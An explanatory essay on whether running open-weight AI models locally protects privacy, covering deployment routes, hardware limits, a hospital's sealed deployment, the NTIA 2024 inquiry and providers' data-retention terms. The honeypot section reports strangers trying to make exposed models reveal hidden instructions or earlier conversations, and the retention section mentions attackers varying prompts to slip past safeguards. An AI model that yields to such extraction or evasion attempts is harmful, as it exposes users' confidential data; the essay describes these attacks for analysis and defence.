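# The privacy and local deployment argument for open-weight AI models

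## What does the argument claim, and how does running a model locally keep data private?

The privacy argument for open-weight AI models is that people who can download a model and run it themselves can use AI on confidential material without giving that material to an AI company. Advocates offer this as a reason for governments not to restrict the public release of such models. The argument depends on a few technical facts about where a model runs, which also limit how far the argument applies.

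The argument mostly concerns large language models, which take in text (a prompt) and produce text in reply. A model's weights, also called parameters, determine what it produces. They are numbers, usually billions of them, that the developer arrives at by training the model on a large amount of text. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. It requires a copy of the weights, a program to do the arithmetic and a computer with enough memory, but no contact with the developer.

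The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users normally reach the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets their own software send prompts to a model on someone else's servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. "Open-source" is a stricter label. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, it implies that the developer also shares the training data and code. The weights matter most for the privacy of prompts, because running the model requires nothing else from the developer.

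### The premises

A compact version of the argument appears in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Open weights, it notes, let users run inference on a local machine or on computing power bought from a cloud company, and so use a model without sharing data with its developer. It names healthcare and finance as fields where this can matter. Spelled out, the reasoning goes:

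1. Some data should not reach the company that provides an AI model.
2. Using a closed model through an API sends the data to that company.
3. Open weights permit inference elsewhere, including on the user's own hardware.
4. So open weights protect that data.

Few people would reject the first premise outright, but its strength depends on the data. Patient records are the clearest case. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) write in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* that hospitals in many countries do not permit the use of outside AI services with clinical data. The second premise accurately describes how an API works, but the harm from sending data depends on the provider's contracts and technical safeguards. The third is true of any model whose weights are public, if the user has a powerful enough computer.

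The conclusion goes further than the premises, which show only that a user *can* keep data away from the developer. They do not show that the user does so, or that nobody else receives the data. The conclusion holds only if inference runs on hardware that the user or their organisation controls (local deployment) and nothing on that hardware passes the data on. The body of NTIA's report says that users avoid sharing data with a model's developers, but the executive summary widens this to "third parties", a much larger group that includes the cloud companies the body allows for.

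### One clinical note, four routes

Suppose a radiologist wants a summary of a long clinical note that contains the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis. There are four common ways to get that summary.

**A closed model through an API.** The radiologist's software sends the note over the internet to the provider. Encryption protects the note on the way, but the provider's server ordinarily has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the provider's systems then hold the full text. The provider can store the note and the summary, and staff with the right access can read them. Van Duijn and colleagues list the resulting risks as interception, attacks that extract data, and a model memorising users' prompts and later repeating them. Memorisation is a risk only if the provider trains on what users send. The contract determines what the provider may keep and for how long.

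In **a hosted open-weight service**, a third party runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access through an API. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied this large market through AI Ping, a service that routes customers' requests to different hosts. In the last quarter of 2025, AI Ping listed 29 hosts, and 24 of them offered at least one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A hospital that uses one of these hosts sends nothing to DeepSeek unless DeepSeek is the host. But the host can read and store the note, just as the closed provider could.

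Another company may also handle the request. Li and colleagues drew their data from the request logs of one such company, AI Ping. The logs recorded each call's model, host, timing and length, and sometimes the type of task. They published only normalised figures for much of this because the logs contained customer-sensitive traces. On this route, open weights let the hospital choose who receives the note, such as a host in its own country or one with stricter terms. That choice has some value, but the note still leaves the hospital.

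With **a self-hosted server**, the note crosses the hospital's internal network to a machine in its own data centre, and no developer or host receives it. The hospital's server administrators can still read it, as can anyone else there with access to the stored chats, logs or backups. Nowak and colleagues stress that these records become internal data assets, which need access controls and retention rules like any others. Renting a machine from a cloud company falls between this route and the previous one. The hospital chooses the software and decides what it logs, but the cloud company owns the hardware and may have the technical means to see the data on it.

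When the model runs on the radiologist's own laptop, the prompt never leaves the device. The model also works offline, so as a precaution the radiologist can disconnect the laptop from the network before opening the note. The remaining risks are those of any laptop. Anyone who can unlock it can read the note and the saved chat, other programs on it may be able to read them too, and a backup program may copy both to a remote server once the laptop reconnects. A laptop is also much easier to lose than a server.

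Only the self-hosted server and the laptop are local deployment, but every route except the first uses an open-weight model. A patient who learns that a product "runs an open model" therefore still knows very little about where the note went.

### Whether the model fits

Hardware decides who can take the two local routes. The main constraint is memory, and the arithmetic is short:

memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

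Developers often release weights at 16 bits each. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB, for its weights. Quantization reduces this by storing each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, the same model needs 35 GB.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
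| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A high-end phone (12 GB) |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A high-end laptop (64 GB) |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | A server with eight 80 GB processors (640 GB) |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

These figures don't include working memory. During inference, the program stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a key–value cache. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests, and for long documents it can account for most of the memory used. The operating system and other programs also need memory.

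This leaves room for only small models on a phone. Apple's iPhone 18 Pro has 12 GB of memory, no more than the previous generation, according to MacRumors (2026). That is enough for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits but not at 16. Laptops can hold larger models. Apple's MacBook Pro comes with up to 64 GB of memory on the M5 Pro chip and up to 128 GB on the M5 Max, according to iClarified (2026). With the maximum memory, either can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits but not at 16.

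Memory speed also limits how fast a model can run, because the computer normally has to read every weight the model uses from memory to produce each token (a word or a piece of one). The M5 Max can read up to 614 GB a second, so a 35 GB model that uses all its weights for every token can produce at most about 17 tokens a second. That is tolerable for one person generating summaries but far too slow to serve a hospital.

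The most capable open-weight models are too large for any laptop. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates about 104 billion at a time. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many sub-networks, or "experts", and a routing step that picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation, but all the experts have to be in memory because the choice changes from token to token, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. At 4 bits per parameter, the full model takes up 1,400 GB, compared with 52 GB for the active parameters alone. That is more than two of the eight-processor servers in the table can hold together. Software can leave part of a model on disk and fetch it when needed, but this slows inference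 drastically.

Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but very few people can run it at home. A small clinic that wanted this model would in practice use a hosting company, so its notes would leave the building. This limit also matters when comparing quality. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but that figure is for the top open-weight models, and a laptop user has to run a smaller one.

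### What can still leave a local machine

A file of weights cannot send data by itself, but the software around it can. The application that loads the model may send usage statistics or crash reports to its maker (telemetry), and a crash report can contain fragments of whatever the program had in memory. Tools are a more obvious route. If the radiologist's assistant can search the web, the model may combine a rare diagnosis, an age and a town from the note in a query, which the search company then receives. The same goes for any outside service the model can call.

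Sometimes the inference itself is not local. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, but *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) notes that it can also pass prompts to models in the cloud. The model names in the paper's data include "deepseek-v4-pro:cloud". A user who picks that name is still working in the same program, but the prompt goes to a remote server.

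A local deployment may also contain a hostile component. It typically combines software from many sources, and an attacker who tampers with one of the components may be able to copy data out. The model's own files can pose this risk, because some models come with code that the user's computer has to run in order to load them. The loading instructions for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* on Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, turn on a setting that allows such code to run. Nothing suggests that Moonshot's code is malicious, but a hospital that follows those instructions is trusting the developer's code on a machine that holds patient data, even though it never sends the developer a prompt.

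### The Bonn deployment

University Hospital Bonn in Germany built its system to address that worry. Nowak and colleagues at the hospital installed DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, on a single server with eight 80 GB graphics processors. They had to quantize the model to make it fit, because even at 8 bits per parameter the weights would take 671 GB, and the server has only 640 GB of graphics memory. They warn that local hosting alone does not rule out leakage if the software has vulnerabilities, if someone configures it wrongly, or if an attacker has compromised a component before it arrives.

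They assumed that some part of the system might already be malicious and designed the rest to contain it. The server accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network. The chat interface and the model run on an inner network that has no route to the internet. A firewall on the host machine blocks outgoing traffic except to certain fixed internal addresses, such as the one that checks staff logins. A monitor watches for outside connections, and the system shuts down the affected software if a forbidden connection becomes possible. Malicious code hidden in the weights could still run, but it would have no way to send data outside the hospital.

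The system passed all the automated tests the team wrote, which try to reach public internet addresses from inside the system and check that the firewall, the login exception and the shutdown mechanism work as intended. For one week in July 2025, 22 radiologists then used it in their daily work, with ten ready-made prompts for tasks such as correcting, simplifying or translating reports. They gave it median scores of 10 out of 10 for stability and 7 for speed. It produced about 25 tokens a second, and the monitor detected no outside connections. Output quality varied by task. For six of the ten prompts, no user reported a critical error, defined as one that could harm a patient if uncorrected. For drafting a report's conclusion from the findings, 3 of the 16 radiologists who tried it reported at least one.

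The hospital required safeguards beyond a firewall before it approved the system. Its data protection officer required the system to delete chats within 30 days, and its information security officer required a live audit. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on the condition that use stayed voluntary and that the hospital did not collect usage statistics to monitor staff. Under those terms, the hospital allowed the system to process patient data without removing names, and it now offers the service to more than 10,000 employees.

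This is good evidence that a large hospital can meet the argument's hidden conditions and satisfy its own regulators, but it is weaker evidence about security. The tests confirm that the barriers work as designed, not that they would withstand a skilled attacker, and the pilot covered one week of light use, with never more than two requests at once. The barriers also separate the system only from the outside, so they don't stop an employee from reading a colleague's chats. Access controls and the 30-day limit have to address that risk. Bonn also has a research IT department that could design all this. The team has published its setup for others to copy, which reduces the work, but someone still has to install and maintain it.

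### Servers open to the internet

Many people who run their own models take far less care. Ollama answers requests through an API that requires no password by default. This is harmless while only the owner's computer can reach the API, but if the owner opens it to the internet, deliberately or by mistake, anyone who finds the address can use it. Elzer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, report that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, lists nearly 20,000 such Ollama servers. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who counted 152,137 over 362 days, a cumulative total that includes servers exposed only briefly.

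To find out what happens to a server in this position, Elzer and colleagues set up four decoys, or honeypots, that imitated Ollama's API but had no model behind them. Two ran in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed replies, while the other tracked each visitor and adapted its answers, so it could, for example, solve a simple sum. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact any of them. Over 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

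That total covers all interactions, and the researchers do not say how many were attacks. About 79% were only requests for the software version or the list of available models, and some of that traffic comes from legitimate services that map the internet. About 56,000 others were prompts to the supposed model, mostly to do trivial sums or repeat a word, probably to check that it worked. Nearly 4,000 were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models.

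Some of this traffic was a clear attempt at exploitation. Some visitors wanted the machine's computing power, in a few cases to mine cryptocurrency. Others went after passwords, access keys and files on the host computer. A smaller group threatened privacy directly by trying to make the model reveal its hidden instructions or earlier conversations, and 138 requests asked for the preceding text in one form or another. It is unclear whether such a request would get anything out of a real server, since the decoys had no model and no user data. The study therefore measures how often strangers make these attempts, but it cannot show how many real prompts they have obtained.

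None of this traffic could have reached the Bonn server directly, because that server does not accept connections from the public internet. Both cases count as local deployment of an open-weight model, so local deployment alone does not guarantee privacy. A doctor who moves patient notes from a closed API to an exposed Ollama server takes them away from a company bound by a contract and makes them accessible to people who have no such obligation.

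## Who has made the argument, and what did the 2024 NTIA inquiry do with it?

Technology companies, civil liberties groups and human rights activists have all argued that open-weight models protect privacy, but they do not all have the same user in mind. The argument has three main versions:

- **Personal privacy:** a person can use AI without an AI company collecting what they type.
- **Organisational control of data:** a hospital, bank or government agency can use AI on confidential records without handing them to a supplier.
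- **Protection from states:** an activist or journalist can use AI without leaving a record at a company that a government could obtain.

A hospital might accept an open-weight model hosted in its own country, but that arrangement wouldn't protect a dissident whose government can order the host to hand over her prompts. Personal privacy depends largely on whether an ordinary phone or laptop can run a model worth using.

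The companies that wrote to the US government's 2024 inquiry mostly made the organisational version of the argument. NTIA, which ran the inquiry, accepted that open weights have this benefit but gave it almost no role in its recommendation.

### What NTIA asked

The inquiry began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and to report to the president on their risks, benefits and possible regulation. The order defined these as broadly trained AI models with at least tens of billions of parameters. They also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

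NTIA published questions for the public in February 2024, in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Two of them mentioned privacy, both as something that open weights might endanger. NTIA asked in Question 2(c) what privacy risks could result from making weights widely available, and in Question 5(b) about safeguards to protect people's well-being, "including privacy", once weights were public. Question 3, on benefits, covered competition, research, safety, equity, national security and human rights, but did not mention privacy.

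NTIA gave advocates a chance to make the argument in Question 1(d), where it asked whether some forms of access to an open model bring more benefit or more risk than others. It listed local hosting and "edge deployment", which means running the model on a device such as a phone. In the background section, NTIA also anticipated the version of the argument about states, saying that open models give individuals and civil society groups tools to resist authoritarian regimes.

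NTIA says it received 332 comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a selection of short summaries, gives the number as 362.

### What commenters told NTIA

Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generators, made the case most fully. Its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) argued that open models let companies and public agencies build their own AI systems without exposing confidential data or depending on a few suppliers. The company thought this mattered most in regulated fields such as health care, finance, public administration and legal services. For individuals, it described local systems as an alternative to services that "harness or harvest personal data".

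In reply to question 1(d), Stability AI said data can leak during inference, which exposes prompts, uploaded documents and outputs, and during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. A company that fine-tunes a model through someone else's API has to upload its training examples, which may be more sensitive than any single prompt. A bank fine-tuning a model to recognise fraud, for instance, might have to send thousands of real cases. Stability AI said local deployment keeps both kinds of data in-house. It added that local deployment protects users from unannounced changes to the model, its price or its terms, which is an argument about independence more than privacy.

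The filing's only evidence of demand was a 2023 survey by Predibase, in which over a third of firms called sharing proprietary data a major obstacle to using language models. The filing does not give the number of firms or explain how Predibase chose them, and Predibase sold tools for customising and running open models. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only that many firms were reluctant to share data. It doesn't show whether open weights overcame that reluctance, or whether a better contract with a closed provider would have done the same.

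Meta, which had released the open-weight model Llama 2 in 2023, also stressed fine-tuning. It wrote that developers can customise some closed models through an API, but that working directly with the weights costs less and gives them more control over their data. It said that local hosting sends nothing back to the model's developer, which matters to people who handle confidential or classified information, and it cited Meditron, a medical model, as an example. It also acknowledged that a model running on a phone, tablet or laptop can be less accurate.

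The usual privacy worry about open weights is that an attacker could use them to extract personal details the model may have memorised from its training data. In its answer to question 2(c), Hugging Face, the company behind the model-sharing site, said that having the weights helps such an attacker only slightly and is rarely the most efficient method of attack. It argued that the privacy risks of using these models come chiefly from APIs that store what users send. It pointed to the Italian authority's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, imposed partly because OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data. Hugging Face also said that local hosting settles "any privacy and sensitive information concerns", but the exposed Ollama servers described earlier disprove this. In the same answer, it conceded that local use is harder to monitor if a user breaks the model's terms.

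All three companies had a commercial interest in open release. Stability AI sold services to help customers adapt and run its models. Meta wanted developers around the world to build on American open models, including its own. Hugging Face's business depended on people sharing models. Anyone can test the central claim by checking whether a model runs without contacting its developer, but the companies' interest is a reason to distrust sweeping words such as "any" and to give more weight to the drawbacks that Meta and Hugging Face volunteered.

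Nonprofit groups also made the argument, but more briefly. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, stated the personal version most clearly. CDT (2024) wrote that models such as Mistral 7B had become small enough to run on a laptop or even a phone, so that data need not "go to anyone's cloud". It included this in a short list of benefits, alongside speed and working offline.

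EleutherAI, a nonprofit research institute that trains open models, argued that open weights make AI usable in settings that require strict privacy. According to the Open Source Initiative, EleutherAI's examples were medicine, government benefits and personal finances. The benefits example extends the argument beyond business secrets, because applicants often have to disclose their income, health and family circumstances, and have little say in which software the agency uses.

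The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy campaign group, took a more neutral position. According to the Open Source Initiative's one-sentence summary, EPIC asked NTIA to weigh the advantages, disadvantages and regulatory difficulties of each degree of openness, and the advantages it credited to open weights were independent evaluation and competition. EPIC's full filing may well go further, but privacy campaigners were evidently not leading the argument for local AI as a privacy measure.

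### What NTIA concluded

In its July 2024 report, NTIA went beyond the questions it had asked and counted data protection among the benefits of open weights. Besides health care and finance, it mentioned schools and other education providers, which might want control over the sensitive data they use for fine-tuning. It also said open weights benefit cyber defence by letting organisations analyse sensitive data without sending it to the owner of a closed model.

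NTIA recognised that this confidentiality has drawbacks. It wrote that local users need not share data with a developer, which limits anyone's ability to monitor use and misuse. It warned that American developers cannot tell when foreign militaries run their models locally. It also noted that developers of open models are at a commercial disadvantage because they generally do not see the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their products.

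The agency then considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while staying ready to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and intervene if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

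NTIA's monitoring plan called for the government to test models, commission research and track how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. None of this involves reading people's prompts, so users' data can stay on their own machines. Local use would mainly obstruct another part of the plan, learning how people use models after release.

Privacy did very little to produce this recommendation, and NTIA could have reached the same conclusion without its passages on data protection. NTIA listed the drawbacks of restricting weights as less transparency, slower research (including safety research), investment moving abroad, possible conflict with the First Amendment, and the likelihood that other countries would release similar models anyway. It did not list the loss of a private way to use AI. It also left privacy out of the trade-offs in its summary of risks and benefits, and it expected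 the main benefits of promoting openness to come from innovation and research.

Advocates can therefore cite the report as official recognition that open weights help protect data, but not as a finding that this benefit outweighs the risks, because NTIA never quantified the benefit or weighed it against any particular harm.

### The models outside the report's scope

The order's definition also excluded the models most relevant to personal privacy from the report. NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as out of scope. That ruled out the models of about 8 billion parameters that a high-end phone can hold, as well as CDT's example, Mistral 7B, which has 7.3 billion. Even Security-BERT, the privacy-preserving tool that NTIA named in its discussion of cyber defence, builds on BERT, a Google model with well under a billion parameters.

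NTIA called the size cut-off a limitation of the report and warned that size is a poor guide to ability. Llama 3 8B, which fell below the cut-off, outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Still, restrictions confined to the models in the report would not have affected models small enough to run on a phone. Organisations running large models on their own servers would have had the most to lose, along with the few individuals whose computers could run one.

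The report's method narrows the benefit further. NTIA said it would count only marginal benefits, which must meet three conditions: open weights must provide more of the benefit than closed models, large dual-use models must provide more of it than smaller models or other technology, and future releases must add something to the models that people can already download.

NTIA did not apply these conditions to privacy, but the result is fairly clear. Privacy easily meets the first, since using a closed model ordinarily means sending data to a provider. The other two are harder to meet, because someone who has already downloaded a small model can keep using it privately whatever the government later decides about large ones. Under NTIA's conditions, the privacy benefit of releasing a new large model is therefore limited to confidential work that existing and smaller models do badly. That benefit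 could still be large for a hospital that needs accurate summaries of long, complicated records.

### What happened after the inquiry

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This did not lift any restrictions on open weights, because NTIA had not proposed any. The agency's recommendations had never been binding, and the new administration wrote its own policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged the release of open models but left the decision to developers. One stated reason was the organisational version of the privacy argument, that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to closed model vendors. The plan gave data protection a more direct role in the case for openness than NTIA had.

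Industry returned to the subject in an open letter dated 24 July 2026, which appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They wrote that open weights allow organisations "to control their own data", adapt models to their needs and run them wherever their business requires. The phrase about controlling data is the letter's only argument about data protection. It appears in a paragraph about customers who fear dependence on a single supplier, and the letter never uses the word "privacy".

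An early count of signatories was apparently a little over 150, and Microsoft reported more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August. Many of them profit when customers run open models. NVIDIA, AMD and Dell sell the hardware, while Ollama and LM Studio make programs for running models locally. Others, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, host open models and so receive their customers' prompts. OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, also signed, but Anthropic is not on the list.

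Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in using AI, gives the fullest recent statement of the argument as it applies to states. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, Gladstein (2026) asks readers to imagine a dissident planning a protest on her laptop overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her queries. A government can demand them, or a spy or rogue employee can steal them. Gladstein adds that AI companies comply with some government requests to stay in business in certain countries. Closed services also tend to require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes many people living under authoritarian rule.

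This is a stronger reason for local inference than a general dislike of data collection, because a leak could lead to prison or death and a contract with the provider offers little protection against a state. But Gladstein overstates the case. He writes that the dissident can run her assistant locally "with no fear of any information being leaked", although the police can seize a laptop or infect it with spyware. He also says nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face, but governments that censor the internet can block such sites.

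Gladstein calls local AI the "holy grail" for dissidents, but the most important concession in his essay is that it is still at an early stage. Anyone can run a small model on a phone, he writes, but such models are not powerful enough for the personal agents that activists need, which carry out whole tasks such as building an app or a website. A high-end laptop can hold a larger model, but many activists don't own one, so the people who most need private AI often can't yet run a model that meets their needs.

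Gladstein and the letter's signatories are advocates. Evidence about what users want comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected about 52,500 posts and 730,000 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, picked out heavily discussed threads on relevant topics, and closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

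Lee and colleagues found that members of a forum devoted to local AI used open models mainly for the privacy of local inference, reliability, the freedom to experiment, and escape from what they saw as censorship by closed models. The two main deterrents were that local software is hard to learn and that closed models perform better at some things, such as handling many languages. This confirms that some people do choose open models for privacy, so the argument doesn't come only from companies addressing regulators. But the study didn't measure how common each motive is, and the forum's members are far more enthusiastic and technically skilled than most people who use a chatbot.

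## Do closed providers' enterprise services answer the concern?

Enterprise services answer much of the concern for large organisations. The main closed providers promise business customers not to train on their data, and Anthropic and OpenAI sign agreements covering health records. Approved customers can also get zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and outputs after answering. Google will install its closed models in a customer's own data centre. Individuals and small organisations get much less, and most of these protections depend on terms that the provider can change.

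### What the providers promise

The easiest promise to get from a provider is that it won't train on customer data. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic makes a similar commitment in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, as does Google in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. If the providers keep their word, this removes the risk of a model memorising prompts.

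But a provider can store data without training on it. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse. Google Cloud may keep them for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the ones its systems flag. Google's rule does not apply to customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, or to models Google designates as "Frontier" or "Advanced AI".

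Zero data retention removes most of this storage, but customers have to apply for it and the provider decides whether to grant it. Some features are also excluded because they have to store data to work. At OpenAI, these include uploaded files, batch jobs and fine-tuning. Stability AI told NTIA that companies leak data through fine-tuning as well as through prompts, and zero data retention does not address the concern about fine-tuning.

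Providers also keep some content they suspect breaks their rules. Anthropic's *API and data retention* policy lets the company hold flagged conversations for up to two years, even for zero-retention customers. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

American hospitals can sign a business associate agreement (BAA), the contract that the health-privacy law HIPAA requires before an outside company handles patient records for them. A BAA lets the provider store data but requires it to protect that data with measures such as encryption, access controls and audit logs. Anthropic's agreement covers only certain features of its API, and the API rejects requests that use any others. Under a BAA, an American radiologist could send the clinical note from the earlier example to a closed model, though the note would still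 leave the hospital.

Customers who worry about where their data goes can pay for regional storage. OpenAI offers it in ten regions, at a 10% surcharge for recent models, but runs inference within the region in only three: the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI can therefore store a Canadian customer's data in Canada but process it abroad. US law can also compel an American company to hand over data that it holds in another country, so storing data outside the United States does not remove it from US jurisdiction.

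### The newest models

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default on its most capable models. It keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and its successors for at least 30 days, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A small group of approved staff can read a retained conversation in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, the rule applies on every platform, including when customers buy the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The most recent model it covers is Fable 5.2, from 9 November.

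Many regulated businesses found these terms hard to accept, so Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to design an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It lets the customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the data and send warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications, but Anthropic may change or withdraw that arrangement.

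OpenAI used the issue to set itself apart. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), it promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed a similar monitoring system. But it reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice. It may then store that customer's content in encrypted form, and staff cannot review it unless the law requires them to. It may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

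Both companies' monitoring systems can move the stored records to the customer's side, but the model still runs elsewhere, so the customer has to send prompts to it.

Enterprise services don't help someone with a personal subscription. Anthropic, for example, doesn't offer zero data retention on its Free, Pro or Max plans. Small organisations may be eligible for enterprise services, but Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *HARISSA* that a vendor contract requires legal review, an IT team and a budget to pay for each query, which many lack. They also note that rural and independent hospitals adopt AI at lower rates than other hospitals.

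### A court order as a test

A court can override a provider's promise to delete data, as happened in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users, who were not parties to the case, had asked it to delete. The newspaper wanted to preserve possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles.

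The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover API customers with zero retention, whose prompts and outputs OpenAI was not storing. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were also exempt, but the Enterprise exemption had a weaker basis, because OpenAI did store Enterprise chats. The judge clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded them.

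District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June. OpenAI's general duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that the court approved in October, but the company had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. These were consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order.

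A court order stopped OpenAI from deleting chats within 30 days as it had promised, but OpenAI still kept its promise not to store chats from zero-retention customers. This matters for Anthropic's newest models because a customer who moves from zero retention to the 30-day default creates records that a court could order Anthropic to preserve, and Anthropic's terms allow for this. Even with zero retention, a court could in principle order a provider to start recording. A dissident like the one in Gladstein's essay would probably use a consumer account, which had no protection from the OpenAI order.

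### Protection that rests on hardware

Confidential computing aims to replace the provider's promise with a technical barrier. An administrator with full control of an ordinary cloud server can read the prompts in its memory, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026). A confidential server encrypts its memory and uses remote attestation to give the customer cryptographic proof of which software it is running.

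Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, brings a similar idea to consumers. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's iPhone or Mac. Apple lists the software that its servers may run in a public, tamper-evident log. Before sending a request, the device verifies that a server is running software from the log, then encrypts the request so that only verified servers can read it. The server deletes the data after responding, and Apple left out the remote-login tools that would let its staff look inside the server. The user needs no contract or approval, but can only use the models that Apple provides.

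Hardware barriers can fail too. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing systems. Someone with physical access to a server can extract secret keys by attaching a cheap device to its memory. A cloud operator has that access, although it would have to attack its own machines. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes how hard it is to hide prompts from the operator while also keeping the model secret from the customer, leaving its outputs unchanged and adding little computation.

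### A closed model in the customer's building

Google sells a more direct solution, Google Distributed Cloud, which puts its hardware and software, including its closed Gemini models, in the customer's own data centre. One version is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early users. The other version stays connected to Google, which manages the hardware. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes using confidential computing there to protect the customer's prompts and Google's weights.

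The table compares these services with the two open-weight routes. "Promise" means that protection depends on a company keeping its word, as it does with BAAs and regional storage. "Hardware" means that it depends on a technical barrier on someone else's server, and "local" means that the data never leaves the organisation.

| Threat | Closed API with zero retention | Confidential computing | Air-gapped closed model on premises | Hosted open-weight service | Self-hosted open-weight model |
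|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the data | Promise | Hardware | Local | Promise | Local |
| Access by the provider's staff | Promise, with exceptions for flagged content | Hardware | Local | Promise | Local |
| A breach at the provider | Promise to store little | Hardware | Local | Promise | Local |
| A court or government demand to the provider | Promise to store little | Hardware | Local | Promise | Local |
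| Foreign jurisdiction | Promise of regional processing, where available | Hardware | Local | Promise, but the customer can choose a host at home | Local |
| A change of terms | Promise, for the length of the contract | Promise | Promise, for the length of the contract | Customer can take the same model to another host | Customer keeps its copy of the weights |

Local deployment protects data only from outsiders who would otherwise receive it. A court can still order the organisation to produce records, and its own staff or a careless configuration can still expose them, as with the open Ollama servers. A hosted open-weight service may also have better terms than those listed in its column. For example, Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for the open models it hosts, but not for many of its own.

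### What open weights still add

An air-gapped Gemini server gives a customer much the same isolation that University Hospital Bonn built around DeepSeek-R1. Running open weights locally and with care is therefore one way to keep data inside an organisation, but not the only one. If a government restricted the release of weights, a bank or ministry could still run a capable model in its own building.

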